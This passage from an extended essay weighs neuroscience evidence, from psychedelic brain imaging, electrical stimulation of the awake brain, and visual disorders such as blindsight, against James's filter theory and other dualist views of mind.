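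It has been hard to judge how well such findings hold across laboratories. Two research groups had even published nearly opposite maps of where psychedelics increase a region's connections with the rest of the brain. *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026) reprocessed 11 datasets in the same way, covering 267 people and five drugs: psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT and ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT. The most consistent effect was stronger coupling between association networks, such as the default mode network, and the networks for vision and bodily sensation. Several single laboratories had stressed a loss of coupling within networks, but this effect was weak to moderate and varied considerably between drugs and networks. Ayahuasca fitted the general pattern poorly, but only nine people had taken it.

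The evidence is still thinner than it looks from the number of publications. The 2025 review *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* covers 71 studies, many of which report increased variability or patterns of connection that shift more. Farré-Colomés, Rublinetska and Soto-Angona (2026), in *Psilocybin effects on brain functional connectivity*, counted only 20 separate datasets for psilocybin, so many of the studies must draw on the same volunteers.

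### James's kettle, glass and organ

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, set out the idea that the brain might limit consciousness in *Human Immortality*, a lecture on life after death published in 1898. He asked his audience to accept without reservation that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that "function" can mean different things. Steam is a function of a kettle because the kettle makes it, and most physiologists assumed that the brain makes consciousness in the same way. But a trigger releases a crossbow string without supplying the force, coloured glass tints and dims light that comes from somewhere else, and an organ's keys control how wind from the air chest escapes through the pipes.

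According to the transmission theory, also called the filter theory, consciousness already exists beyond the brain, and each brain, like the glass or the keys, lets some through in a limited and distorted form. Damage or drugs would change what comes through, and death would end one person's stream of consciousness in this world without destroying its source. Unlike the instrument theory, this theory allows the brain to shape thought itself, so it is compatible with a drunk person's muddled reasoning.

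James thought the theory had other advantages. Consciousness would not have to come into existence afresh in every brain. He also believed that some mediums knew things they could not have learned through the senses, and on his theory such knowledge would only have to pass an unusually low barrier. But he saw a problem for anyone hoping to survive death. People want to keep their own particular character, and on this theory that character is largely due to the brain.

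Other writers held versions of the idea. Henri Bergson argued in *Matter and Memory* (1896) that the brain selects memories that are useful for action rather than storing them. Aldous Huxley took mescaline in 1953 and drew on Bergson, by way of C. D. Broad, in *The Doors of Perception*. He described the brain as a "reducing valve" that cuts "Mind at Large" down to the trickle a person needs to survive. He suggested that mescaline reduces the brain's supply of glucose, so the valve works less efficiently and more gets through. The psychologist Edward Kelly and others revived James's theory in *Irreducible Mind* (2007).

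After 2012, the filter picture seemed to have data behind it. Carhart-Harris and colleagues themselves compared their result to Huxley's valve, though they meant that the brain constrains its own activity. Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher who holds that reality is entirely mental, went further. If brains produce experience, he argued, a richer experience should need more brain activity, and under psychedelics it seems to come with less. (For Kastrup the filter is something of a metaphor, since he thinks the brain is only how a mind looks from outside.)

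### Testing the filter

Kastrup's argument depends on overall brain activity falling, but scans have given conflicting results on whether it does. The evidence counts against Huxley's guess about glucose, since glucose consumption rises under psilocybin.

Even if psychedelics did reduce brain activity, physicalists could still expect experience to depend on the pattern of activity rather than its amount, as the large but monotonous brain responses under xenon already suggested. A cinema screen is brightest when the projector shows plain white, and it dims when a picture appears, because a picture needs dark areas as well as bright ones. Psychedelics make activity more varied and less synchronized, and greater disruption goes with a stronger experience. These findings are roughly what physicalists should expect, although nobody knows why this change in pattern should feel as it does.

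James supposed that the barrier is lowest when the brain is fully active and rises in heavy sleep, so he would not have expected less activity to go with more consciousness. His version fits ordinary life and propofol, but it makes the 2012 result a puzzle rather than a confirmation. Someone who holds instead that a quieter brain lets more through has to explain why propofol, which quiets the brain far more than psilocybin does, lets nothing through. The best answer is probably that only some activity does the filtering, perhaps in the default mode network, while other activity is needed for transmission. This implies that damage to the filtering regions should lastingly enlarge consciousness.

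There is a little evidence of this sort. In 2010 Cosimo Urgesi and colleagues found that patients scored higher on a questionnaire about self-transcendence after surgeons removed tumours from the rear part of the parietal cortex. People also occasionally develop a new artistic or musical ability after a head injury. But these gains are small or rare, and damage to the cortex far more often costs people sight, speech or memory. Comparing the brain to an organ fits these losses better than comparing it to a valve, since breaking an organ's keys silences notes. But a theory that damage removes abilities because the brain was transmitting them predicts the same losses as physicalism.

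The filter theory can explain why a single receptor matters so much. The receptor that ketanserin blocks might be the part that opens the valve, so blocking it would keep the valve closed. The effect of blocking dopamine receptors is harder to explain. Psilocybin then brought less bliss and more dread while the hallucinations continued, so a filter would have to handle these separately. The more the brain's chemistry determines the character of an experience, the less is left for a source beyond the brain to contribute.

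If consciousness did enter from outside the brain, it might bring information with it. James saw this, which is why he treated mediums as important evidence. The drug trials described above asked people how they felt but did not test whether they had learned anything they couldn't have known otherwise. A well-controlled trial showing that they had would be serious evidence for transmission, and physicalists would struggle to explain it.

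Some defenders of the theory have held that no evidence could count against it. James quotes F. C. S. Schiller, an Oxford philosopher who held a more elaborate version and thought that "no evidence in favor of Materialism can possibly affect" it. If a man loses consciousness when his brain is injured, Schiller wrote, one can just as well say that the injury destroyed the mechanism through which consciousness showed itself. Schiller considered this a strength, but if the theory fits every possible result equally well, no result can support it. Its defenders therefore cannot consistently cite the reduced blood flow under psilocybin in the 2012 scans as support while dismissing unfavourable scans as irrelevant.

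### Is production any better explained?

James replied to people who find the transmission theory extravagant that science, strictly speaking, shows only "bare concomitant variation", meaning that consciousness changes when brain activity changes. Whether the brain produces or transmits consciousness is a further, metaphysical question, and nobody can describe how either would work. We understand roughly how a kettle makes steam, because water and steam are both molecules in motion, but we have no such understanding of how nerve cells could make a feeling. He concluded that the two theories are "exactly on a par" as far as argument goes.

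He was right that correlation does not settle the matter, and the experiments since 1998 have changed this less than one might hope. Experiments with ketanserin show that activating a receptor causes the experience, not just that the two vary together. But a transmission theorist can accept this, since opening a valve causes water to flow without creating the water.

The claim that the theories are on a par is more doubtful. Both have to explain why a given brain state goes with a given experience, but the transmission theory also adds a store of consciousness outside the brain that nobody has detected independently. James would answer that one store is simpler than billions of separate acts of creation. That has some force against a property dualist who thinks each brain generates something non-physical, but much less against an identity theorist, who thinks there is no second thing for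 the brain to produce. In a note to the lecture, James says he has adopted the ordinary dualist assumption that feelings and physical facts are made of different stuff, which an identity theorist rejects.

Identity theorists still have to explain why a given kind of brain activity feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. Gennaro and Fishman discuss this problem, which Joseph Levine named the "explanatory gap" in 1983. Levine regarded it mainly as a gap in our understanding, which leaves open whether experiences are physical. If he is right, James's point that nobody can explain how the brain produces consciousness does little to make it more likely that the brain transmits it. Someone who thinks the gap can't be closed has a reason to doubt physicalism, but that reason applies equally to the experience of seeing a red apple while sober.

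### Psychedelics and beliefs about the mind

Some people come away from a psychedelic experience doubting that the mind is physical. In a 2021 study, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony or retreat. On average, participants moved away from physicalist views and towards panpsychism, and most of the shifts were still present six months later. People who were more impressionable beforehand tended to shift more. In 2022 Sandeep Nayak and Roland Griffiths published a survey of people who said a psychedelic had changed one of their beliefs. By their own recollection, the share who thought plants were conscious had risen from 26% to 61%.

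Surveys like these have weaknesses. People who sign up for a ceremony may be looking for a spiritual experience, and they often discuss it with others who hold spiritual beliefs. A survey that recruits only people whose beliefs changed also can't show how common such changes are. Nayak and colleagues later questioned people before and after they took psilocybin on their own initiative. Participants again attributed consciousness to more things afterwards, but their belief in dualism changed little or not at all. It is therefore uncertain whether psychedelics reliably turn people into dualists.

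Even if they did, it would be weak evidence about the mind, because both sides can explain it. A transmission theorist would say that people had glimpsed something beyond the brain. A physicalist would say that a drug had disturbed the processes that maintain a person's ordinary sense of self, which *felt* like leaving the self behind. The philosopher Chris Letheby defends the second kind of account, and argues that patients may benefit from psychedelic therapy even if the metaphysical beliefs that sometimes come with it are false.

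A belief isn't wrong merely because a drug led to it, though, since someone might think more clearly after coffee. William James, who had experimented with nitrous oxide, held in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that mystical states may rightly convince those who have them, but that no one else has a duty to agree. The usual way to decide whether to trust a person in an altered state is to test them on questions with known answers. When volunteers in the 1998 Zurich experiment had to remember where a dot had appeared on a screen, they were no more accurate on psilocybin than on placebo, and they took longer to answer.

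## Electrical stimulation of the brain in awake patients

An electrode acts on a few millimetres of the brain, whereas anaesthetics and psychedelics spread through all of it, and an awake patient can say within seconds what has changed. Surgeons stimulate the brain mainly to find out which tissue they can safely remove. In the process they have collected thousands of descriptions of what it is like when current reaches a particular patch of cortex. Physicalists cite the experiences that the current produces as evidence for their view, while some dualists argue from what it fails to produce. The most prominent of these dualists was the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who pioneered the method and decided late in life that the brain alone could not explain the mind.

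### From the operating room to the epilepsy ward

W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes an early experiment by the Cincinnati doctor Roberts Bartholow, who in 1874 pushed needles into the exposed brain of a woman with cancer of the scalp and skull. A weak current made muscles contract on the opposite side of her body, and her arm tingled. When he raised the current, she had convulsions and fell into a coma. She died before he could repeat the experiment.

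Penfield, who worked in Montreal, stimulated the brains of awake patients to find where their epileptic seizures began. Many people with epilepsy have a warning sensation, or aura, just before a seizure, such as a smell or a sudden fear. Penfield reasoned that the aura came from the place where the seizure began. The brain has no pain receptors, so he could open the skull under local anaesthetic and touch different points on the cortex with an electrode until the patient felt the aura. He then removed the tissue there, unless it lay close to a region needed for language.

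Penfield also stimulated a great deal of healthy cortex. Current in the motor strip moved parts of the body, and current in the sensory strip made them tingle. Stimulating the primary visual area produced flashes and colours, but stimulating just outside it made one patient see robbers coming at him with guns. Another patient heard a Beethoven symphony so clearly that he accused Penfield of turning on a radio. Stimulating the temporal lobe could make the present moment seem familiar or frightening, or produce a scene, such as an office with a man leaning on a desk. Penfield hesitated to call these scenes memories, because patients said they were more like vivid dreams. He also suspected that the current mostly stopped neurons from working normally, so the scenes might have come from other parts of the brain that those neurons usually inhibit.

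Today surgeons often implant electrodes and leave them in place for a week or two while waiting for seizures. Some electrodes are small discs on a flexible sheet that lies on the cortex, and others are thin probes that reach deeper. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) describes how Josef Parvizi, a neurologist at Stanford, tested such patients. He passed 50 pulses a second between two neighbouring contacts, usually at 2 to 10 milliamps, and then asked an open question such as "Did you notice anything?" If the patient had noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current until something happened or he reached the safety limit.

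Patients may report something because they think the doctor expects it. To check for this, Parvizi sometimes pressed the same buttons and asked the same questions without delivering any current. Patients reported an effect in 11 of 116 such sham trials, or nearly one in ten. Five of the false reports came from one patient, and 60 of the 67 patients made none. The overall rate is still higher than *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (Raccah, Block and Fox, 2021) suggests when it calls false reports "extremely rare". But Fox and colleagues also left out any site where a sham trial had produced a report, and where time allowed they checked that a second stimulation had the same effect as the first.

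These patients have epilepsy, and years of seizures may have reorganized their brains. Researchers exclude sites that show epileptic activity, and Raccah and colleagues cite evidence that even epileptic tissue responds normally between seizures. Coverage is also uneven, because doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures begin. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that the occipital and parietal lobes often get too few electrodes.

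### Where the current has an effect

Fox and colleagues pooled results from 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Stimulation had an effect that the patient noticed at 573 of them (37.3%). The rate varied widely between brain networks. It was 55% in the somatomotor network, which handles touch and movement, and 52% in the visual network, but only 32% in the frontoparietal network, which people use for demanding tasks, and 21% in the default mode network.

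The kind of effect depended on the network too. In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network 89% were bodily sensations or movements. One patient saw a blue and silver star, and another felt his fingers close by themselves. Stimulating the default mode network and its neighbours produced effects less often, but the effects were more varied and included emotions and memories.

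The current at the silent sites went up to 6.5 milliamps on average, while 4.7 was enough to produce an effect at the sites that responded, so the silent sites had not simply received less current. But all the currents were within safe limits, which Fox and colleagues think may be too low to guarantee a noticeable effect even in tissue that could produce one.

In a later Stanford study, *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated the insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temporal and frontal lobes, in 50 patients. Stimulation had an effect at about half the sites. In the rear of the insula, it produced tingling, pain or warmth, but never cold. Some sites produced only pain, and others nearby only warmth. Further forward, patients felt waves of energy or movement in the abdomen, chest or throat,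 and five became anxious. At the front tip, 87% of the electrodes had no effect.

In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites in 63 patients, covering the cingulate cortex (a band on the inner face of each hemisphere) and the precuneus behind it. About 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement in part of the body, and 13% produced something harder to describe, such as floating in space. Sites a few millimetres apart could produce quite different effects, or only one of them might produce any effect. To find out why, the researchers sent single pulses into the sites and recorded where else in the brain a response appeared. Sites that produced simple bodily feelings were strongly connected to the rear of the insula, while sites up to five millimetres away that produced no effect were not. The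 experience therefore depends on the current's effects elsewhere in the brain as well as at the electrode.

### Faces, letters and the will to persevere

Some effects of stimulation are much more specific than a tingle or a flash. Patches of cortex in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, respond mainly to faces. Raccah and colleagues report that stimulating them selectively changes how a face looks. One patient quoted by Fox and colleagues told the doctor, "You just turned into somebody else," and added that the doctor's nose had sagged to the left. The doctor's face and the light reaching the patient's eyes had not changed.

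Electrical current in the visual cortex makes people see spots of light. Engineers designing implants for the blind had hoped that several spots at once would form a shape, like pixels on a screen, but this method did not produce letters in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020). When the researchers instead switched on the electrodes one after another, so that the current traced the outline of a letter across the cortex, four sighted people and two blind people could say which letter it was.

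Suggestion can't easily explain this result. A patient who reports a vague feeling may be trying to please the doctor, but wanting to please wouldn't help a blind person name the letter that the experimenter has chosen.

In 2013 Parvizi and colleagues described producing something closer to a state of character by stimulating the front part of the middle cingulate cortex in two patients. Raccah and colleagues quote the first, who felt as if he was "driving into a storm" but said it was more of a positive feeling, of having to push harder to get through. The second felt that he had to fight something and would make it. Both patients' hearts beat faster. Sham stimulation had no effect, according to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, and neither did current in regions only five millimetres away. Parvizi concluded that human virtues such as perseverance are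 anchored in the operation of brain cells. An outside researcher quoted by National Geographic found the results striking but urged caution, which seems right with only two patients.

It is simpler to suppose that the current caused the patient's determination, along with the foreboding and the racing heart, than that it caused only the latter two and the patient's mind responded to them with resolve. A dualist could give the second explanation, and it is possible, but the patients whom insular stimulation made anxious reported nervousness and no resolve.

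Feelings of determination produced by stimulation are harder for the instrument theory to explain than flashes and tingles. Descartes expected the brain to supply the mind with sensations, so an electrode that makes a patient see a star or feel pain only does what the senses normally do. But the theory attributes determination to the mind itself.

### Wanting to move

The same is true of the intention to act. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake brain surgery. The patients had tumours, but Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* reports that in six of the seven the tumour was far from the areas tested.

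Current in the right lower parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Current in the same region on the left made them want to move their lips or talk. When the current was stronger, they believed they had moved or talked, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. In *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, the science writer Ed Yong quotes a patient who first felt "a desire to lick my lips". After more current, the patient said: "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

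Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs and firmly denied it. One bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked if he had felt anything. So the feeling of having moved and the movement itself can each occur without the other.

Itzhak Fried and colleagues had already produced urges to move in 1991 by stimulating another region, the supplementary motor area. A stronger current there produced the movement itself. Those urges felt irresistible, as if they went beyond the patient's own will. Desmurget's patients used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting.

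It is unclear how close this comes to a real decision. None of Desmurget's patients acted on the desire. *Free will debates*, a review critical of such experiments, argues that the parietal cortex may only make people aware of an intention formed elsewhere. It adds that nobody tested whether the patients could tell an evoked intention from one of their own.

### Penfield's case for dualism

Penfield began his career assuming that once scientists understood the brain, they would understand the mind. By *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he had changed his view. When he moved a patient's hand with the electrode and asked about it, the patient would say that Penfield had moved it. Patients could also watch a scene from the past while knowing they were in an operating room. He knew of no place in the cortex where stimulation would make a patient believe or decide anything. He thought the simplest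 explanation was that "our being is to be explained on the basis of two fundamental elements", the brain and the mind.

In a 1970 lecture, published as *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), Penfield said that scientists should reserve judgment about the ultimate nature of things, while using the language of dualism because they had no other. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, he admitted that he could not prove his later view.

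Patients' remarks that these movements feel like someone else's doing are weak evidence for dualism, because physicalists would expect them too. The motor cortex is one of the last stages before a command leaves the brain for the muscles, so current there can move a hand without the activity that normally comes before a voluntary movement. Physicalists would also expect stimulation of an earlier stage to produce something that feels more like one's own wish, and in the parietal cortex it does.

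Penfield's point about belief was stronger, but he overlooked some of his own results. A patient who finds an unfamiliar room familiar during stimulation has a false impression of her past, which is at least close to a false belief. Desmurget's patients went further and believed they had moved or spoken when they hadn't. These beliefs were about the patient's own body in the last few seconds, and nobody has used an electrode to convince a patient that a theorem is true. Penfield might have said that the mind had merely drawn the natural conclusion from false sensations.

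### A million stimulations and no abstract thought

Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook, has turned Penfield's observation into a statistical argument. In *How a Neurosurgeon Showed That Abstract Thought Is Immaterial*, he estimates that Penfield performed 1,100 awake operations of about eight hours each, with two stimulations a minute, or nearly 1,000 per patient and 1.1 million in all. The stimulations made patients move, perceive things, feel emotions or remember, but according to Egnor none produced an abstract thought. He asks how many times stimulation must fail to produce one before scientists conclude that abstract thought does not come from the brain.

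The total is almost certainly too high. Penfield could have reached it only by stimulating throughout every operation, leaving no time to open the skull, remove tissue and close up. Egnor gave a figure in the hundreds of thousands in earlier versions of the argument, on Mindful Hack (2008) and Mind Matters (2020). *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a modern series with 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients, or about 25 each. At that rate Penfield would have made about 28,000. His method was different and he may have made several times as many, but the argument doesn't depend on a million, because tens of thousands of stimulations without an abstract thought would still need explaining.

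A more serious problem is that some stimulations have produced thoughts. Popa, Donos and colleagues (2016), in *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography*, found that this happened in three of 52 patients in Bucharest. In all three, the current was in or just beneath the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One was listing words when, she said, the current replaced the word in her mind "with the idea of leaving". Another had a thought that seemed to come from nowhere. The third said it was as if someone had erased all his thoughts and put something else in their place.

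Raccah and colleagues describe similar cases from Liu, Friedman and colleagues (2020), *Forced conceptual thought induced by electrical stimulation of the left prefrontal gyrus*. One patient found herself thinking of a game that children play in summer but couldn't name it. Another thought of a person but had no mental image of them and couldn't describe them.

Egnor could fairly reply that he has in mind things like justice or calculus, not a children's game. He could add that the patients were remembering, and some of them may have been. But the idea of leaving is neither a memory nor a perception, so stimulation can produce responses outside his four kinds. Penfield himself had evidence of this, since he and Herbert Jasper introduced the term "forced thinking" for thoughts that intrude at the start of some frontal-lobe seizures, which are bursts of abnormal electrical activity.

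Such cases are rare, and Raccah and colleagues say they should be treated with considerable caution. All the effective sites on the side of the prefrontal cortex were towards its rear. Nobody has reported any effect from stimulating the very front of the brain.

### Why an electrode might miss a thought

Egnor's argument assumes that stimulation would occasionally evoke abstract thoughts if the brain produced them. Physicalists have good reason to think it would hardly ever do so. A typical stimulation acts directly on around 500,000 cells, according to an estimate cited by Fox and colleagues, and nobody is sure whether it excites them, inhibits them or does some of each.

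In the visual and somatomotor areas, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things, so stimulating them together can produce a spot of light or a tingle. In the association cortex, a single neuron may respond to a mixture of perception, action and intention, and its neighbours to different mixtures, so stimulating them together may produce no particular experience. These areas also have many long-distance connections, and the effect of the current quickly weakens as it spreads through them. Fox and colleagues regard this explanation as plausible but say that the exact reason for the low response rates is still unknown.

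In the letter experiments, participants saw spots rather than letters as long as researchers switched on the electrodes together. This did not show that the brain plays no part in seeing letters, and Egnor, who counts perception among the things stimulation can evoke, would presumably agree. The researchers needed a better pattern of stimulation, and repeating the old one would not have helped. Similarly, if a crude current has almost no chance of producing a thought about mercy even when the brain does all the thinking, a million failures are hardly more informative than a thousand.

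A reader objected to Egnor that one electrode could hardly activate the network needed for an abstract thought, and mentioned that Penfield evoked complex memories in only about 5% of cases. Egnor replied that 5% of 1.1 million stimulations is 55,000 that did activate complex networks, and that none of them led to an abstract thought. However, the 5% seems to refer to patients. In a 1963 review, Penfield and Phanor Perot reported such experiences in 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated, so the number of successful stimulations must be far smaller than 55,000.

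Still, the memories show that a single electrode can set off something complicated, and physicalists should explain why it sets off scenes more easily than reasoning. One possibility is that a remembered scene already exists as a connected pattern, so activating part of it can bring back the rest, much as a smell can bring back a memory. Doing a sum requires a series of steps in the right order, which a five-second burst of identical pulses is unlikely to drive. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known.

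Patients may also fail to recognize that stimulation caused a thought. Someone whose foot jerks knows that the doctor did it, but someone who suddenly thinks about fairness while lying in a hospital bed may assume that her mind has wandered. Fox and colleagues accept that some effects in the default mode network may go unreported for this reason, but they doubt that this explains the whole difference between networks, because patients were good at telling real stimulation from sham.

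Stimulation can also interfere with thinking already under way. Popa's patients stopped counting or listing words when the current came on. Most of the testing at Stanford took place while patients were at rest, so it would have missed such effects. But interference wouldn't persuade Egnor, who could say that the mind needs a working brain to express its thoughts, even if the brain does not produce them.

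### Experiments that would count for more

For a physicalist, the most useful result would be a successful repeat of the letter experiment with concepts. Researchers would record a person's brain activity while she thought about several ideas, recreate one of the patterns with many fine electrodes, and ask her which idea had come to mind. She would have to answer correctly more often than chance and report no such idea in sham trials. Suitable electrodes are still at an early stage. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* describes a blind person who had 96 tiny electrodes in the visual cortex for six months, and a concept probably involves far more of the brain than those electrodes covered. A decision would be even harder to produce, because the patient would have to carry it out and regard it as her own.

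The same experiment would support Egnor's side if electrodes could reproduce any perception, emotion or memory on demand, but an equally faithful copy of the activity that accompanies reasoning never produced a thought. Physicalists would then have a lot to explain. Neither side has the result it needs. So far, stimulation has worked best where the current's crude pattern most resembles what the neurons there normally do.

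Even if stimulation evoked an abstract thought, this would refute only dualists like Penfield and Egnor, who think that the intellect and will do not come from the brain. On Swinburne's view, brain events cause thoughts in the soul, so he would expect the right current to cause a thought about justice just as it causes a flash of light. Property dualists would expect the same.

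## Damage to the visual brain

An electrode adds something to experience for a few seconds, whereas a stroke or head injury can permanently remove part of it, and which part depends on where the damage is. The instrument theory looks most plausible for vision, since damage to the visual brain might spoil only the pictures that reach an independent mind.

### Colour, motion and faces

Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. V1 in each hemisphere handles the opposite half of what both eyes see. From there signals spread to dozens of other areas along two main routes. The lower route, towards the temporal lobe, deals mostly with what things are, including their colour, while the upper route, towards the parietal lobe, deals mostly with where things are and how to act on them.

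Damage to the underside of the visual cortex in both hemispheres can take away a person's experience of colour, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia. Patients describe everything as grey, sometimes a dirty grey, although their eyes still have all three kinds of colour-sensitive cell. One patient, M.S., could find the border between two patches that differed only in colour, even though he said they looked the same. His brain was still using information about colour, but he no longer experienced colour.

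The patient L.M. lost the ability to see movement. In 1978 a blood clot damaged both sides of her brain, including an area towards the side called V5 or MT. Josef Zihl and colleagues reported in 1983 that tea seemed frozen to her as she poured it, so she couldn't tell when to stop. People in a room seemed to be suddenly here or there, and a car that had looked far away was suddenly very near. She could still see colours, recognize objects, and follow movement by touch or sound.

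People with prosopagnosia can see that something is a face but not whose it is. Gennaro and Fishman trace the condition to damage in the fusiform gyrus, where electrical stimulation can distort how faces look. Many patients still recognize a friend by voice, so they have not forgotten the person.

When damage removes one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. L.M., who lost the ability to see motion but could still see colour, is an example. Her case alone doesn't show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Seeing motion might just be harder than seeing colour, so that any damage to a single system handling both would affect motion first. But some patients with achromatopsia lose colour and still see motion, which rules out this explanation. Together, the two kinds of case form a double dissociation, which is good evidence that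 seeing colour and seeing motion depend on at least partly different machinery.

An instrument theorist can say that in all three conditions the mind no longer receives information about colour, motion or identity. This description works, but it requires the brain to do much of the processing. To explain prosopagnosia, for example, the theorist must accept that the brain normally identifies a face before the mind receives that information.

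### Seeing without knowing it

Someone who loses V1 in one hemisphere goes blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the early 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested a man known as DB, who said he saw nothing on his left. They flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it had been. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eyes moved only roughly to the right places, but he pointed to them much more accurately. He could also guess well above chance whether he had been shown an X or an O. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

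Blindsight probably relies on routes from the eye that bypass V1. One runs through the midbrain and another goes from the thalamus straight to V5. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) cites a scanning study of 17 patients with damage to V1, in which every patient with blindsight had an intact connection between the thalamus and V5.

The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident at the age of eight. Researchers usually test him with a forced choice. A shape appears in the first or second of two short intervals, and GY must say which, even if he thinks he is guessing. Chance is 50%. When Robert Kentridge and colleagues told him where to expect a small black disc, he scored 98% at one place and 97% at another, but he reported being aware of the disc on fewer than two-thirds of those trials. He can score nearly 100%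 when judging the direction of a moving pattern, but closer to 60 or 70% in harder tasks.

Popular accounts exaggerate what patients with blindsight can do. DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had probably told X from O by the slant of the lines. Patients describe their blind side in odd and often hesitant terms. GY compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Another patient, EY, said of a light he could reach for, "It looks like nothing at all."

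### Faint vision and a strict criterion

These remarks might describe very poor conscious vision rather than none. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues for this view in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He argues that patients deny seeing because they set a strict standard for what counts as seeing.

His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. The strength of the brain's signal varies from moment to moment even without a light, and a light raises its average. The size of this increase, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, written *d′*. The criterion, *c*, is how strong the signal must be before the person reports a light, measured from the midpoint between the averages with and without one.

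Suppose a person's *d′* and *c* are both 2. She will say yes to only 16% of the lights. But in a forced choice between two intervals, she needs no criterion. She can pick the interval with the stronger signal, and she will be right 92% of the time. She would look like a case of blindsight, even though both results come from a single signal. When Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion, it was about 2 for yes-or-no questions and about 0 for forced choices.

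If Phillips is right, changing the question should bring out reports of experience. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he *saw* something, and he hardly responded outside the centre of his vision. When they asked him to press when he was *aware* of something, he responded in large parts of his blind field. Graded scales have a similar effect. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a woman, SL, who had lost V1 in her left hemisphere. On a four-point scale, she rated as weak experiences some trials that she would have called guesses if her only options had been "seen" and "guessed". When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

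Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), object that SL scored at chance on four of the five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her awareness can't have guided her answers. More generally, a vague sense that *something* happened does not explain how a patient knows which way a line slants.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light as well as anyone else, by its position. GY's blind side might likewise give him an experience that is useful but so unlike ordinary sight that he won't call it seeing. Michel and Lau reply that GY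 wasn't generally cautious about his blind side, because he bet money on his answers there as readily as on his sighted-side answers. They also cite evidence that ordinary observers find it hard to use different criteria for different locations.

Phillips also disagrees with Michel and Lau about how to explain another result. In theory, a person's sensitivity in a forced choice between two intervals should be √2 times her sensitivity in a yes-or-no task. This held for GY's sighted side, and for moving stimuli on his blind side. For static stimuli on his blind side, he did better in the forced choice than this rule predicts, as if he were using information that he could not use in the yes-or-no task. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion for saying yes varies from trial to trial, which would lower his yes-or-no scores without affecting his forced choices. Phillips accepts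 this and thinks GY has too little past experience of such stimuli to keep the criterion steady. Michel and Lau think it varies because he has no conscious experience of them. Neither explanation has much independent support.

More recent work favours Phillips in at least some patients. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the visual pathway while recording their pupils, blinks and tiny eye movements. One man never pressed the key for targets on his blind side, but his eyes reacted to stimuli there. In an interview he mentioned occasional feelings of movement or vibration, which he had taken to be random. When asked to press whenever he had such a feeling, he responded to 54% of the targets and never when nothing was shown. Based on his original answers,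 he would have been classed as having no experience of the targets. Eye reactions are not a reliable substitute for reports, though, because another patient's eyes responded to stimuli she almost never noticed.

Some patients may also have the opposite problem. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes 17 patients, four of whom could sense that something had appeared but could not identify it above chance, a pattern called "blindsense". Derrien and colleagues, some of whom were on the team that tested these patients, put the share at half and say the idea needs further confirmation.

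Phillips's account probably fits many of the reported cases, and the dispute over GY's static stimuli is still open. Either way, damage to V1 removes visual experience or reduces it to shadows. Blindsight doesn't give dualists an example of a mental difference without a physical one, since a brain without V1 is physically very different from an intact one. The dispute gives more reason to distrust patients' reports than to doubt physicalism.

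### Half of a remembered square

Neglect is a more direct test of the instrument theory. It usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, often in the parietal lobe. Patients stop noticing things on their left, though they need not be blind on that side. They may eat only the food on the right of the plate or bump into doorframes on the left. *Unconscious mental imagery* cites an experiment in which patients who crossed out lines on a page marked only those on the right. When they had to erase the lines instead, they worked their way across and eventually erased those on the left too.

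An instrument theorist could say that neglect stops information from the left from reaching the mind. In that case, neglect should not affect a scene that the patient recalls from memory.

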